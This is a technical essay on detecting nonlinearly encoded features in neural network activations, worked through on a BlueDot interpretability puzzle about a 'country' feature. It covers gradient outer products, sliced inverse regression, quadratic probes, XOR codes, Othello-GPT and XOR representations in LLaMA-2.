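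Several fields use the same matrix. Engineers who study computer simulations call the span of its leading eigenvectors the active subspace. Machine learning researchers call the matrix itself the average gradient outer product. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) cites statistical work on it from 1989.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues propose that training makes WᵀW roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product at a layer's input, where W is the matrix of weights the layer applies to that input. In five-hidden-layer networks trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. If this holds in the puzzle, you can find the directions that matter from the weights leading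 out of layer L, without running any sentences. But the weights would show the directions for all eight features together, which is the same problem PCA has.

The gradient calculation can have the same problem. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives the formula for a function with several outputs, which is equivalent to summing the matrices for each output. To isolate country, the analyst should use the country output alone.

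Radhakrishnan and colleagues also show that gradients can reveal features an analyst did not expect. They trained a network to recognise whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and the gradient matrix highlighted the eyes. Giving every test photograph the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 per cent. A probe trained on the lips might well have predicted the label without revealing that the network relied more on the eyes.

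Many properties of interest in a language model have no corresponding output to differentiate. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead fits a kernel probe to labelled activations and computes the probe's gradient matrix. It recommends this method for targets that depend nonlinearly on a low-dimensional projection or need more than one dimension. The resulting directions are the ones the probe's output depends on, so they need the same checks as a bottleneck plane.

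Subtracting the average gradient before forming the matrix would turn it into a covariance matrix. This hardly matters for a symmetric code, because the average gradient is near zero. For a linear feature, however, all the gradients are alike, so subtracting their average would remove the direction that the analyst is looking for. The choice of which output to differentiate also affects the result. The network's output probability is nearly flat when it is near 0 or 1, so a matrix computed from probabilities mostly reflects the sentences with intermediate probabilities. The logit does not flatten out in this way.

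### Comparing the two planes

The entrant who trained the bottleneck probe compared the probe's plane with the gradient plane and reported an overlap of 0.757. Identical planes have an overlap of 1, and random planes in 64 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.18.

The baseline indicates how to read the score. Let P and Q be 64 × 2 matrices with orthonormal columns that span the two planes. The singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the two principal angles, which describe how far one plane is tilted from the other. A natural score is their root mean square:

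overlap = √((cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2)

The score is most likely the root-mean-square cosine between the two planes, since this matches the reported 0.18 for random planes. In 64 dimensions, an average of 2/64 of a random unit vector's squared length falls in any fixed plane, so the average squared cosine between two random planes is 2/64, and its square root is 0.177. A plain average of the two cosines would give about 0.14, and the larger cosine alone about 0.22.

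An overlap of 0.757 is far above chance, but the planes clearly differ. The score could come from two principal angles of about 41°, or from planes that share one direction exactly while their second directions differ by about 67°. The second case would be unsurprising, since a single direction already gives 94.7 per cent accuracy and getting the other one right adds little. Reporting the two angles separately would distinguish these cases. On the error scale of Kapla and colleagues, which equals √(1 − overlap²), the distance between the planes is 0.65.

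Part of the mismatch may have no effect on the predictions. If a unit outputs zero for nearly every sentence, the probe's weights on it get almost no training signal and stay close to their random starting values. These weights tilt the plane in the 64-dimensional space but hardly change where any sentence lands in the plot. With 53 such units, the tilt could noticeably lower the overlap. An analyst could check by removing these units from both planes and recalculating the overlap. With 11 dimensions left, the random baseline would be √(2/11), or about 0.43, so a score of 0.757 would be less impressive than it is in 64 dimensions.

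The probe may also have learned a poorer plane than the network's. Across seeds, the most accurate probes overlapped the gradient plane by 0.68 to 0.76, and the weaker ones by about 0.33. Starting the probe from the gradient plane, as Kapla and colleagues recommend, would probably improve it, but the overlap would no longer be an independent check. Erasing the probe plane tests it directly. When the entrant moved every sentence to the same average position within that plane, the network's accuracy on country fell to 0.501.

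### Sliced inverse regression and its relatives

Statisticians call this problem sufficient dimension reduction, which means finding a matrix B such that the label depends on h only through the projections Bᵀh. *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2024) distinguishes preserving the label's average from preserving its whole distribution. For a yes/no label these are the same, because the average is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution.

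Some methods need no neural network. They first standardise the activation vectors so that the variance is 1 in every direction, which removes the differences in total spread that lead PCA to the wrong directions. They then divide the data into slices by label, so a yes/no feature gives two slices.

Sliced inverse regression, which Li introduced in 1991, looks at the mean of each slice. If slice s contains a share pₛ of the data and has mean vector mₛ, the method takes the top eigenvectors of

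Σ pₛ mₛ mₛᵀ

With two slices, this matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue, so the method can find at most one direction. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) explains the method's close link to linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier. The method fails where a linear probe fails. It cannot recover any relevant direction if the response depends symmetrically on the projection, as *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2019) notes. In *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (2014), Prendergast and Garnham treat this as a common obstacle for people who reduce dimensions to plot their data.

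Sliced average variance estimation, by Cook and Weisberg, also looks at the spread. If Vₛ is the covariance matrix of slice s after standardising, and I is the identity matrix, the method takes the top eigenvectors of

Σ pₛ (I − Vₛ)²

Both methods are easy to apply to the four-point example. The positions −3, −1, +1 and +3 have variance 5, so standardising divides them by √5. The country sentences and the others both have mean zero, and sliced inverse regression gives the axis a score of 0. Their variances are 1/5 and 9/5, or 0.2 and 1.8. Sliced average variance estimation gives

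½(1 − 0.2)² + ½(1 − 1.8)² = 0.64

On the question axis, both groups have variance 1 after standardising, so the score is 0. Only the second method therefore finds the country axis. If we slice by food instead, the means are about ±0.89, and sliced inverse regression finds the same axis with a score of 0.8.

*Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) reports that, under certain regularity conditions, the directions found by the second method include those found by the first. The usual guarantee for either method also assumes elliptically symmetric data, shaped like a stretched or squashed round cloud (*Inverse regression for ridge recovery II*, 2018). These conditions are a problem at layer L because activations after a ReLU are never negative, many are exactly zero, and eight yes/no features split the rest into clumps. Standardising also divides by the spread in each direction,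 which inflates rare activity in the 53 mostly silent units unless the analyst leaves them out.

When the assumptions fail, sliced average variance estimation can select a direction that adds no information about the feature. Suppose another axis holds y = x × e, where e is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, unrelated to x. The variance of y is 1 for country sentences and 9 for the rest, so its score is also 0.64, even though x alone determines the answer. An analyst can catch this by training a nonlinear probe on x and then on x and y together. The probe will perform no better with y included, apart from chance, so y can be dropped.

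## Reading the shape with quadratic surfaces

After reducing the layer to a few dimensions, an analyst can work out what kind of surface separates the country sentences from the rest. The entrant who produced the AUC table tested the simplest shapes first and tried a curved boundary only when those failed.

### Class centres and vector length

The cheapest test was the nearest-mean rule, which did no better than guessing on country, with an accuracy of 0.495. The entrant concluded that the country sentences have no single common centre, but the test can't show that. It answers "country" when

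|h − μ₁|² < |h − μ₀|²

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the sentences with and without a country. If we expand both sides, |h|² cancels and only terms linear in h remain. The nearest-mean rule is therefore a linear probe with its boundary halfway between the means, and it fails whenever the means coincide. In the four-point example it can't choose between the classes, even though the country points lie closer to the shared centre. The result makes two clouds around clearly different centres unlikely. It leaves open a compact group inside a wider one.

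The next test used the length of the activation vector as the score. The AUC was 0.21, so country sentences usually have shorter vectors, and ranking by shortness gives 0.79. Reversing the score is valid because length involves no training. If two classes share a mean vector μ, the average of |h|² in each class equals |μ|² plus the total variance of that class. Shorter vectors therefore suggest that the country sentences spread less around the shared mean.

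For a single sentence, length is a poor measure of distance from the centre. It measures distance from the origin, which after a ReLU is the corner of the space where every unit is silent. If the code has its centre at m, the squared length is

|h|² = |m|² + 2m·(h − m) + |h − m|²

The last term is the squared distance we want, but if the code is symmetric about m, the linear projection 2m·(h − m) only adds noise. Suppose a single unit encodes the four points as 1, 3, 5 and 7, with country at 3 and 5. Ranking by length then separates country from the other points no better than chance, while ranking by distance from 4 separates them perfectly. Subtracting the mean activation vector first would fix this, but the distance would still weight every direction equally, including those that only encode other features.

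### The quadratic score and its eigenvalues

A quadratic probe can weight directions differently. It computes

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric matrix, w a vector and b a number, and it answers "country" when s(x) is positive. To train one, the analyst gives logistic regression the squares and pairwise products of the inputs as extra inputs. The coefficient of xᵢ² becomes the diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ, and half the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ goes into each of Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ.

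The entrant used the first eight principal components as inputs. A quadratic in n inputs has (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 coefficients, according to Lee and Kondor's formula for polynomial probes. Eight inputs give 45 coefficients, while all 64 would give 2,145, more than the 1,500 sentences in the entrant's sample. The quadratic probe on eight components had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.487 for the linear probe, so a single quadratic surface separates most of the sentences.

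The eigenvalues of A show which kind of surface it is. The eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on are perpendicular axes along which the cross terms disappear:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + ...

Moving away from the centre along qᵢ, in either direction, counts against country if λᵢ is negative, counts in favour of country if λᵢ is positive, and has no effect if λᵢ is zero.

| Eigenvalues of A | Boundary | Country sentences |
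|---|---|---|
| All negative | Ellipsoid | Inside it |
| All positive | Ellipsoid | Outside it |
| Some positive, some negative | Hyperboloid, from a saddle-shaped score | Far out along some axes, near the centre along others |
| One negative, the rest near zero | Two parallel flat sheets | In the band between them |
| Two negative and similar, the rest near zero | Tube with an elliptical cross-section | In a disc when projected onto the plane of the two axes |

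A saddle would appear if a feature were the XOR of two others on separate axes, because the score −x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½.

The table assumes that the linear term wᵀx only moves the centre. When no eigenvalue is zero, we can complete the square:

s(x) = (x − c)ᵀA(x − c) + b′, with c = −½A⁻¹w and b′ = b − ¼wᵀA⁻¹w

The surface can be an ellipsoid around the country sentences only if b′ is positive, and it then extends √(b′/|λᵢ|) from the centre c along each axis qᵢ. If an eigenvalue is zero but w has a component along its axis, the surface is parabolic along that axis instead.

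The image classifier in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* shows why the linear term matters. Its class 0 contains the images whose similarity s to a reference pattern lies between −17,305 and −7,762. This band is centred on −12,533.5 and has a half-width of 4,771.5, so the rule is (s + 12,533.5)² < 4,771.5², which expands to include the linear term 25,067s. A threshold on s² alone depends only on distance from zero, so it can't isolate the band. In the BlueDot puzzle, the entrant read the shape from xᵀAx without w. This is reasonable if the centre of the code is close to the overall mean, because principal component analysis moves that mean to zero.

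### Why unequal spread gives a quadratic boundary

We can derive the quadratic form exactly for two Gaussian clouds. The best classifier compares the classes' probability densities f₁ and f₀ at the point x. For a Gaussian with its mean at the origin and covariance matrix Σ, the log density is

log f(x) = constant − ½ log|Σ| − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x

where |Σ| is the determinant. Suppose both classes have this mean and are equally common. Subtracting one log density from the other gives

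log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) = ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|) − ½xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x

The linear term is zero, and A = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹). Narsky (2005), in *StatPatternRecognition*, gives the general formula for unequal means and calls the linear discriminant useless when the means coincide. If the country class has less variance in every direction, all the eigenvalues of A are negative and the boundary is an ellipsoid around the country class.

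On the axis of the four-point example, the country points have variance 1 and the others have variance 9, so A = ½(1/9 − 1) = −4/9. The constant is ½ log 9 ≈ 1.10, which puts the boundary at x = ±1.57, between the country points at ±1 and the others at ±3. On the question axis both classes have the same variance, so the eigenvalue is zero and the quadratic probe does not use that axis, although principal component analysis ranked it first.

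Neither the four points nor the activations at layer L are Gaussian, but a quadratic boundary can still work, and logistic regression fits one without assuming a Gaussian shape. Narsky applies the Gaussian formula to a round signal cloud in an evenly spread background and gets a closed boundary around the signal. He also warns that dropping the quadratic term can occasionally improve predictions when the classes aren't Gaussian or there are too few data to estimate their covariances.

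Some quadratic probes can't represent a band or a disc. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) study a probe that fits a subspace through the origin to each class and picks the class whose subspace is closest in angle to the activation vector. They prove that the probe is quadratic, since it compares sums of squared projections. Stretching an activation vector doesn't change its angle to any of the subspaces, so the probe can't separate classes that differ only in distance from the origin. For example, both classes on the four-point axis span the same line, so the probe can't tell them apart.

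Ketha and Ramaswamy's results also show why one probe beating another is not necessarily evidence of a nonlinear code. On networks trained with partly shuffled labels, a simple linear probe often did better than the subspace probe. The subspace probe did much better in two early layers of the image classifier ResNet-18, but they note that some other linear probe might match it there.

### The spectrum at layer L

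The quadratic probe for country had eight eigenvalues. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, and the next was −2.58. Five others lay between −0.93 and −0.07, and the only positive one was 0.70.

Seven of the values are negative, so moving away from the centre lowers the score for country along almost every axis. The one positive value technically makes the surface a hyperboloid, but it is small enough that sampling noise or the choice of components could have produced it. Refitting on other sentences would show whether its sign is stable.

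In the plane of the two leading axes, the boundary is an ellipse about √(8.47/2.58) = 1.8 times as long as it is wide, because its width along each axis varies with the inverse square root of that axis's eigenvalue. This suggests a less extreme shape than the entrant described, who called the geometry essentially one-dimensional because the leading eigenvalue is more than three times the next. A long band would need a much larger ratio of eigenvalues.

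Eigenvalue ratios also depend on the units of each axis. If we divide every position on the four-point axis by 10, the variances become 0.01 and 0.09 and the eigenvalue changes from −0.44 to −44, although the axis separates the classes as well as before. An invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues (Sylvester's law of inertia), but not the eigenvalues' sizes. To rank the axes, an analyst can first scale each input to variance 1, or test each axis separately.

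The entrant tested the leading axis separately and got an AUC of 0.944. When mapped back into the layer's 64 dimensions, this axis had a cosine of 0.874 with the food probe's direction (an angle of about 29°). The next largest cosines were 0.384 for number and 0.328 for sentiment, while those for question and person were close to zero. With about 11 active units, random directions would typically have cosines of around 0.3 in magnitude, so only food stands out.

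The squared projection onto the food direction then predicted country with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the full quadratic probe. This can happen because the food direction need not lie within the first eight principal components. The food axis carries most of the information about country but probably not all of it, although the entrant concluded that it carries all. An AUC of 0.976 means that the axis ranks 2.4 per cent of pairs wrongly, about twice as many as a quadratic probe with twelve components (AUC about 0.99) or the small network (0.987).

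The histograms in *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* give independent support for a band.

### The same sentences in a plane

The entrant who trained the bottleneck probe described a different shape, a dartboard, with country encoded in the distance from the centre and the combination of food and sentiment in the direction. In the corrected two-dimensional plot, the country sentences form four small blobs around the centre, and the other sentences lie a little further out behind them.

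A classifier given only a sentence's direction from the centre predicted food with 98.3 per cent accuracy and sentiment with 98.0 per cent. Its accuracy for country was 46.3 per cent, close to guessing, but the radius separates the country classes quite well.

The two pictures fit together if food sets the sign of one coordinate, sentiment sets the sign of the other, and country sets the distance from the centre. Suppose the inner clusters are at distance 1 and the outer ones at distance 3, each 30° above or below the food axis:

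| | Country sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Position (food axis, second axis) | (±0.87, ±0.50) | (±2.60, ±1.50) |
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from zero along the food axis | 0.87 | 2.60 |
| Distance from zero along the second axis | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The same eight clusters form a perfect magnitude code along the food axis and four blobs inside four others in the plane. Food and sentiment remain linear because each is the sign of a coordinate. The arrangement also implies that the squared projection onto the sentiment direction should predict country, perhaps less well than the squared projection onto the food direction does. The entrants' write-ups don't report that test, which would be easy to run.

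### A ring seen from the side

The entrant with the bottleneck probe explained the high accuracy of a single learned direction by noting that a disc inside a ring looks like a band when viewed edge-on. Some ring points also land in the middle segment, and we can calculate how many.

Let the country sentences fill a disc of radius r, and spread the others evenly around a circle of radius R. A point on the circle at angle θ has the horizontal coordinate R cos θ. It falls within r of the centre line when |cos θ| < r/R, which happens near the top and bottom of the circle. Each of those two arcs covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r/R), so the share of the ring inside the band is

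4 arcsin(r/R) / 2π = (2/π) arcsin(r/R)

At r/R = 1/3, this is about 22 per cent. The band contains the whole disc, so if the classes are equally common, the accuracy is about 89 per cent. A histogram would look much like that of a band code, with the country sentences in the middle and most of the others on either side.

The single direction's measured accuracy of 94.7 per cent is hard to get from an even ring. Even if every error came from ring points inside the band, only 10.6 per cent of the ring could lie there, which requires R to be about six times r. The food axis's AUC of 0.976 is similarly hard to get. If the country points fill the disc evenly, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.91 at r/R = 1/3, and reaching 0.976 requires a ring about eleven times as wide as the disc. But the entrant's plot shows the outer sentences only a little further out than the inner ones.

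### One axis or two, ring or clusters

BlueDot lists both entrants among the correct submissions, so we have to use the measurements to choose between their descriptions. The best evidence for a second dimension is that the bottleneck probe's error fell from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent when it gained a second direction. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same probe design. If the feature were a pure band along one axis, adding a direction would have reduced the error only by chance or by making training easier.

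The gradients also suggest a plane, since two dimensions held 97.3 per cent of their variation. The share held by the leading direction alone would be more informative, because under a pure band code the second direction would hold almost nothing. All the gradients would lie along one line, pointing in opposite directions on either side of the centre.

A circular code does not fit well either. The entrant classified sentences by their distance from the centre of the plane with 94.8 per cent accuracy, about the same as with the single learned direction. A small network given both coordinates reached 97.3 per cent. The plane therefore contains information that distance from the centre does not capture, which is consistent with a country region that is longer in one direction than in the other. The eigenvalues also suggest an elongated region, although they come from a different set of directions.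 The evidence favours a two-dimensional code in which an axis close to the food direction provides most of the information.

The outer sentences are more likely to form clusters than an even ring. Food and sentiment are both yes/no features, so encoding them by direction requires only four directions, and the entrant saw four blobs among the country sentences. The high accuracy of single axes also suggests that few of the outer sentences lie above or below the centre, where an even ring would put some. The write-up describes the outer group less precisely than the inner one, so a plot of the outer sentences' angles would be stronger evidence than the inner blobs.

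The quadratic probe alone can't distinguish points spread evenly around a circle from four equal clusters at the corners of a square inscribed in that circle. Both have variance R²/2 in every direction, where R is the circle's radius. The Gaussian formula for A depends only on the means and covariances, so it gives the same eigenvalues for both.

Rotating a single axis through the plane does distinguish them. Suppose four inner clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin and four outer ones at distance 3, along the two diagonals of a square. On an axis parallel to a side of the square, every outer cluster is further from zero than every inner one, so the AUC for nearness to zero is 1. On an axis along a diagonal, half the outer clusters project to zero and the AUC falls to 0.625. A disc inside an even ring would give the same AUC at every angle.

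## When the nonlinear feature is a linear feature under another label

The band and the disc describe where country sentences lie in layer L. The entrant who plotted linear probe accuracy by layer described the code as an XOR with food instead, because the direction for country reverses between sentences with and without a food. About half the sentences mention a food, so the two opposite shifts cancel on average.

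The entrant tested this by undoing the reversal. They projected each activation vector onto the axis along which country varies within the food groups, then multiplied the result by +1 for sentences with a food and −1 for the rest. Linear accuracy for country rose from 0.43 to 0.93.

If this description is right, country might look nonlinear only because of how we chose the labels. The layer could represent two other properties linearly, with country as a combination of them.

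### Country as an interaction with food

Let F stand for food and C for country, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The positions in the four-point example are then

x = 2F − FC

For instance, a sentence with a food and no country has x = 2 + 1 = 3. Statisticians call the product FC an interaction. The formula has no term in C alone, so a linear probe cannot detect country.

Multiplying by F gives Fx = 2 − C, because F² = 1. Fx is 1 for country sentences and 3 for the others, so one threshold separates them. Fx also equals |x|, because x has the same sign as F. So in this example, the band and the XOR are two descriptions of the same arrangement.

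An analyst who takes the food sign from the labels adds information that didn't come from the layer. This matters little at layer L, where a linear probe for food has an AUC of 0.996 and can supply the sign instead. The accuracy of 0.93 is slightly below the 0.96 of a nonlinear probe, perhaps because a second direction also carries some of the code.

The cancellation depends on the dataset as well as the network. Suppose a share q of the sentences mention a food, and this share is the same for sentences with and without a country. On the four-point axis, country sentences score above every non-country sentence without a food and below every non-country sentence with one, so the AUC of x for country is 1 − q. The AUC is 0.5 when q is 0.5, but 0.8 when q is 0.2. An analyst can test the XOR description by removing most of the food sentences and retraining the linear probe, which should then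 beat chance.

### The labels and the activations are separate questions

The entrant who produced the AUC table had found that no AND, OR or XOR of two other labels matches country, which seems to contradict the XOR description. The lowest of the 63 match rates was 48.6 per cent, so country isn't the negation of one of these combinations either.

Only 21 of the 63 tests, the XOR tests, could have matched country exactly. Country is true for about half of the sentences. If two features are independent and each is true half the time, their XOR is also true for half of the sentences, but their AND is true for a quarter and their OR for three quarters.

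The entrant's test shows that, in the data, we can't work out from two of a sentence's other labels whether it mentions a country. The XOR description is instead about the activations, where the effect of country depends on food. In the four-point example, food and country are independent labels, but x contains their product.

The 63 tests did not include the label relevant to the XOR description, "exactly one of food and country", because it is built from country itself. In the entrant's sample of 1,500 sentences, this label is true for 767 and agrees with the country label for 749, or 49.9 per cent. Any two of food, country and the combined label are almost unrelated to each other, but together they determine the third. Nothing in the labels makes country a more basic feature than the combination.

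### A linear probe for the combined label

Suppose the layer in the four-point example also holds food on a separate axis, with the value y = F. Subtracting twice this value from x removes the food term and leaves −FC, which is +1 when exactly one of the two features is true:

| Food | Country | x | y | x − 2y | Exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | −1 | −1 | no |
| no | yes | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |
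| yes | yes | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| yes | no | +3 | +1 | +1 | yes |

The combined label is now linearly encoded, but country still isn't. In the plane of x and y, the four groups form a parallelogram with the two country groups at opposite corners, so no straight line separates those two from the other two.

Without the separate food axis, the four groups lie on one line and the combined label alternates along it. The AUC of x for the combined label is then 0.75. A linear probe trained at layer L to predict "exactly one of food and country" could therefore help distinguish the two cases. An AUC near 1 would mean that country is the XOR of two linearly represented features. An AUC near 0.75 would favour a single axis for both food and country.

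The detailed public write-ups don't report this test. A simpler version needs only the four groups' mean activation vectors. The analyst compares the shift that country produces among food sentences with the shift from the non-food mean to the food mean. If the two shifts are parallel, the groups lie on a line. If they point in clearly different directions, the combined label should be linear, provided the spread within each group is small enough.

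The existing measurements don't settle whether there is a separate interaction direction. The main axis of the quadratic probe for country was about 29° from the direction of the linear food probe, so there could be one. However, the quadratic probe used only eight principal components, while the food direction came from the full layer, so some of the angle may come from this difference in fitting.

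### Black and white, or mine and yours

Changing the labels resolved a similar question about a model of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. They ran the same probes on an untrained network with random weights for comparison. The table gives error rates in per cent after four of the eight layers:

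| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear, trained | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Linear, random weights | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Nonlinear, random weights | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

The linear probe's error on the trained model was at least 20.4 per cent in all eight layers. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

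If the linear probe recognised occupied tiles reliably, it was only slightly better than a coin toss at telling black from white. About 47 per cent of tiles hold a disc, so always answering "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The linear error rates are much better than that, but a probe that recognised every occupied tile and guessed its colour at random would be wrong only about 23.5 per cent of the time.

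In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same trained model with different labels. They classified each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, and found that the model represents these labels linearly.

These labels suit the task because the model predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when stated in terms of the mover's own discs and the opponent's. A disc's colour then depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is. When black is about to move, "mine" means black, and one move later it means white. The two cases are about equally common over a whole game, so the colour signal nearly cancels, just as country does across the food groups.

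A later replication with a smaller model on a 6 × 6 board measured both parts of this explanation. A linear probe distinguished the player's discs from the opponent's with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and another linear probe identified odd and even moves with 100 per cent accuracy through most of the network. The turn normally alternates, so a nonlinear probe could recover colour by combining these two features. The low error of the nonlinear probes in the original study therefore didn't require a nonlinear encoding.

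There is also a reason to expect linear features in general. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that proponents of the linear account suggested such features are convenient because a matrix multiplication can easily pick out a different subset of them for each unit in the next layer.

Finding labels that make a feature linear does not show that the network uses the feature in that form. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports on smaller versions of Othello-GPT, the smallest with one layer and one attention head. Linear probes with the new labels worked about as well on this model's only layer as on the first layer of larger models. The single-layer model produced legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Its predictions did not depend causally on the linear board representation, although those of a model with four layers and one head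 did.

The comparison with the puzzle is limited because "mine" helps predict a legal move, whereas "exactly one of food and country" is not a classifier output and has no obvious use beyond helping to compute country. If the layer encodes it linearly, the reason would have to be something other than usefulness for the task.

### Do language models represent arbitrary XORs?

Large language models may represent such combinations even when they have no obvious use. This question came up in a discussion of contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a model's representation of truth without using truth labels. In an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind, the method sometimes detected whether the prompt ended in "banana" or "shed" instead of detecting truth. Rohin Shah, who defended the result, explained that the model linearly represented the XOR of this irrelevant feature with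 the true/false answer in the prompt. The method removes the answer itself by subtracting group means, but this leaves the XOR in place.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to disprove this but found evidence for it. He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, and put "Alice:" before half and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of the language model LLaMA-2-13B, recorded at the final full stop. One probe predicted with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared in the statement. Similar XORs were also linearly represented in the other cases he tried.

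#### Objections to the experiment

Some commenters worried that the dataset was too small, because a few other probes had scored well below 50 per cent. Marks traced the low scores to how he had split the data. If more of the true statements about India are in the training set, fewer remain for the test set, so a probe that learns the pattern does worse than guessing. This is a form of the anti-learning effect described earlier, and it could also have lowered the linear accuracies for country if the entrants split one balanced pool of sentences. A rerun with 10,000 inputs removed the very low scores.

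An XOR probe also needs a higher baseline than 50 per cent. When the four combinations are equally common, "a or b" matches "exactly one of a and b" in three cases out of four, so a linear probe for "a or b" can reach 75 per cent accuracy without any XOR direction. One commenter probed another model on product reviews and got above 90 per cent on each feature but at most 75 per cent on their XOR. Others found that probes on the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75 per cent only in its last layer at one point in training.

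Marks also shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and repeated his probes. The simple word features remained linear, but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75 per cent accuracy. So the XOR in the trained model was not just a result of passing words through a large network with arbitrary weights.

#### Where the XORs could come from

The commenters proposed several explanations. One uses the identity

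a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

with each feature equal to 0 or 1. A language model might have a reason to compute the AND, for instance to recognise "Michael Jordan" from a first name and a surname. If it stores the result along a separate direction, a linear probe can also read the XOR. This is harder to believe for "Alice" and "not", so Marks leaned towards a version in which a probe adds up weak signals from many useful features.

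Another explanation is interference. If the same attention heads carry information about both features, the vector for one may change slightly when the other is present. Any consistent change acts as an interaction term, like FC in the puzzle, and a probe can detect it if it has its own direction. In a test on random ReLU networks, XORs became linear when the input contained many copies of each feature but not when it contained only one, which partly supports the idea that they can arise by accident.

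These accounts predict that XOR directions are weaker than those for ordinary features, which affects whether probes generalise. Suppose we train a probe for feature a on data where b is always false. Then a XOR b equals a in all the training data, so the probe uses both directions. If a varies by ±1 along its own direction and the XOR by ±s, a probe that weights each direction by its variation gives a score of ±(1 + s²). When b becomes true, the XOR reverses and the score falls to ±(1 − s²). At s = 1 the score is zero and the probe fails, but at s = 0.5 it still classifies a correctly, with a smaller margin.

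The measurements are consistent with a weak XOR direction. "Not" and "Alice" were visible along the first and third principal components, while their XOR was visible only after about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was poorer.

#### How many XORs can fit

A layer cannot represent every XOR linearly if it has many features. A commenter proved this using Forster's theorem, which gives a lower bound on the dimension needed to realise a pattern of signs. For n yes/no features in all combinations, linear access to every XOR of any number of them requires

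d + 1 ≥ 2^(n/2)

where d is the number of dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each layer, which rules this out for 25 features or more. In the puzzle, the 11 regularly active units are too few to represent every XOR of all eight features, since 2⁴ is 16. They could still represent the XOR of food and country.

There are 16 ways to label four points yes or no. If the points lie in a plane, straight lines can produce at most 14 of these labellings, so one label and its negation are always missing. For an ordinary square with food and country along its sides, the missing label is their XOR. In the parallelogram from the toy example, the missing label is country. A third dimension makes all 16 possible, and Marks's results imply that this is the case for "Alice" and "not".

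### Slicing before naming a shape

These cases suggest checking the other features before calling a code nonlinear. Slicing means dividing the sentences by another feature and probing each group separately. For country at layer L, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the sentences by each of the other seven features in turn, and train a linear probe for country within each half.
2. If both halves give good scores, apply the probe from one half to the other. An AUC near 0 shows that the direction reverses.
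3. Train linear probes on the full set for the XOR of country with each other feature. Compare their scores with those for XORs that don't involve country.

AUC is a better measure than accuracy for the second step. On the four-point axis, a probe trained on non-food sentences puts its threshold near −2. Both food groups lie above that threshold, so the probe classifies every food sentence as a country sentence and is right half the time, which looks like chance. But the AUC among food sentences is 0, because every country sentence scores below every non-country sentence.

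The comparison in the last step helps avoid mistaking a common by-product for the encoding the network uses. If many unrelated XORs are also linear, a good score for country XOR food does little to explain why country is nonlinear.

Slicing can also help decide between the two shapes the entrants described. If country depends only on distance from zero along the food axis, dividing the sentences by food should make country linear, but dividing them by sentiment should not. If the sentences form inner and outer clusters in four directions set by food and sentiment, either division should make country linear. The public write-ups report the result of dividing by food but not by sentiment.

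The slicing feature must not be defined using the target. Among sentences where exactly one of food and country is true, "country" just means "not food". A linear probe for country would succeed on these sentences by reading food, regardless of how, or whether, the layer encodes country.

Dividing the sentences by a single feature may also be too coarse. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* built a new model in which three features (question, number and colour) select which of eight units stores country. A linear probe on the whole layer had an accuracy of 0.636. Dividing the sentences by all three features gives eight groups, and within each group a single unit always stores country. A dataset of 1,500 sentences would leave fewer than 200 in each group, so searching through many such combinations would require more data.

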